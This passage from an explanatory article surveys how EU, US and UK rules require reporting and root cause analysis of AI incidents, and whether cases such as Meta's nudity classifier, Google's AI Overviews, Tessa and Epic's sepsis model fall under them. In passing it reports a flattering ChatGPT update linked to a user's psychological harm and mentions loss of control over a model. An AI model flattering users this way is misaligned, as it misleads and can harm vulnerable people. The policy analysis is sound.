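A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Under *Article 113*, this part has applied since 2 August 2025. ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office's full enforcement role was due to begin a year later, despite the delays elsewhere.

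The code of practice sets out how a developer can meet these duties. According to the summary in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the evidence and the developer's response. It must also include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the 2026 regulation, such codes have limited legal effect, though developers can rely on an approved code to show that they comply.

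In 2025 Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to carry out a root cause analysis or what information to use. Without that guidance, a developer could submit a vague explanation and claim to have met the requirement. The developer's report also goes to the authorities, not to the practitioner who gave the warning.

US state laws require even less. California's SB 53 requires developers to report catastrophes to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, but not to find out why they happened. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, but it doesn't require them to investigate failures either.

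### Systems that fall outside the rules

Meta's nudity classifier falls outside every rule in the table. It is not a medical device or a general-purpose model, and removing a breast cancer post is not a serious incident under any of these laws. The Oversight Board can recommend that Meta look for the cause, but Meta can decline.

Google doesn't sell its search engine as a medical device, so the device rules are unlikely to apply to its AI Overviews. But the AI Office supervises AI systems in very large search engines, as Cuatrecasas explains. It can inspect them and must publish its decisions on breaches, which journalists could then read. A misleading summary of liver tests, however, would have to be reported as a serious incident only if a patient was seriously harmed and someone connected the harm with the model.

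The same condition would apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025, before the EU duties began. If a similar update led to a case like Allan Brooks's today, much would depend on whether the AI Office counted severe psychological distress as serious harm to health.

Tessa is a borderline case under US medical device law, which can cover software meant to prevent an illness. The FDA does not enforce its rules against many low-risk health apps, and Tessa was far too small for the laws on very large models to apply. Probably no one would have had a legal duty to find out where the snack advice came from.

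Epic's sepsis model may also fall outside the US device rule, which exempts some decision support software if clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves. That exemption fits a sepsis score poorly, because a busy nurse sees a number and can't easily verify how the software calculated it.

Babylon's symptom checker was a registered medical device, and current British rules would cover a new product like it. Even when a product is covered, the UK regulator may not act on a warning about it. It told David Watkins that several of his concerns fell outside its remit.

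Whether the device rules cover the invented pharmacy chatbot depends on what the chain says it is for. A British chain that offers it as a way to search medicine leaflets might stay outside the rules, while a rival that advertises personal advice on doses would probably fall under them, even if both chatbots gave the same wrong dose for the same child.
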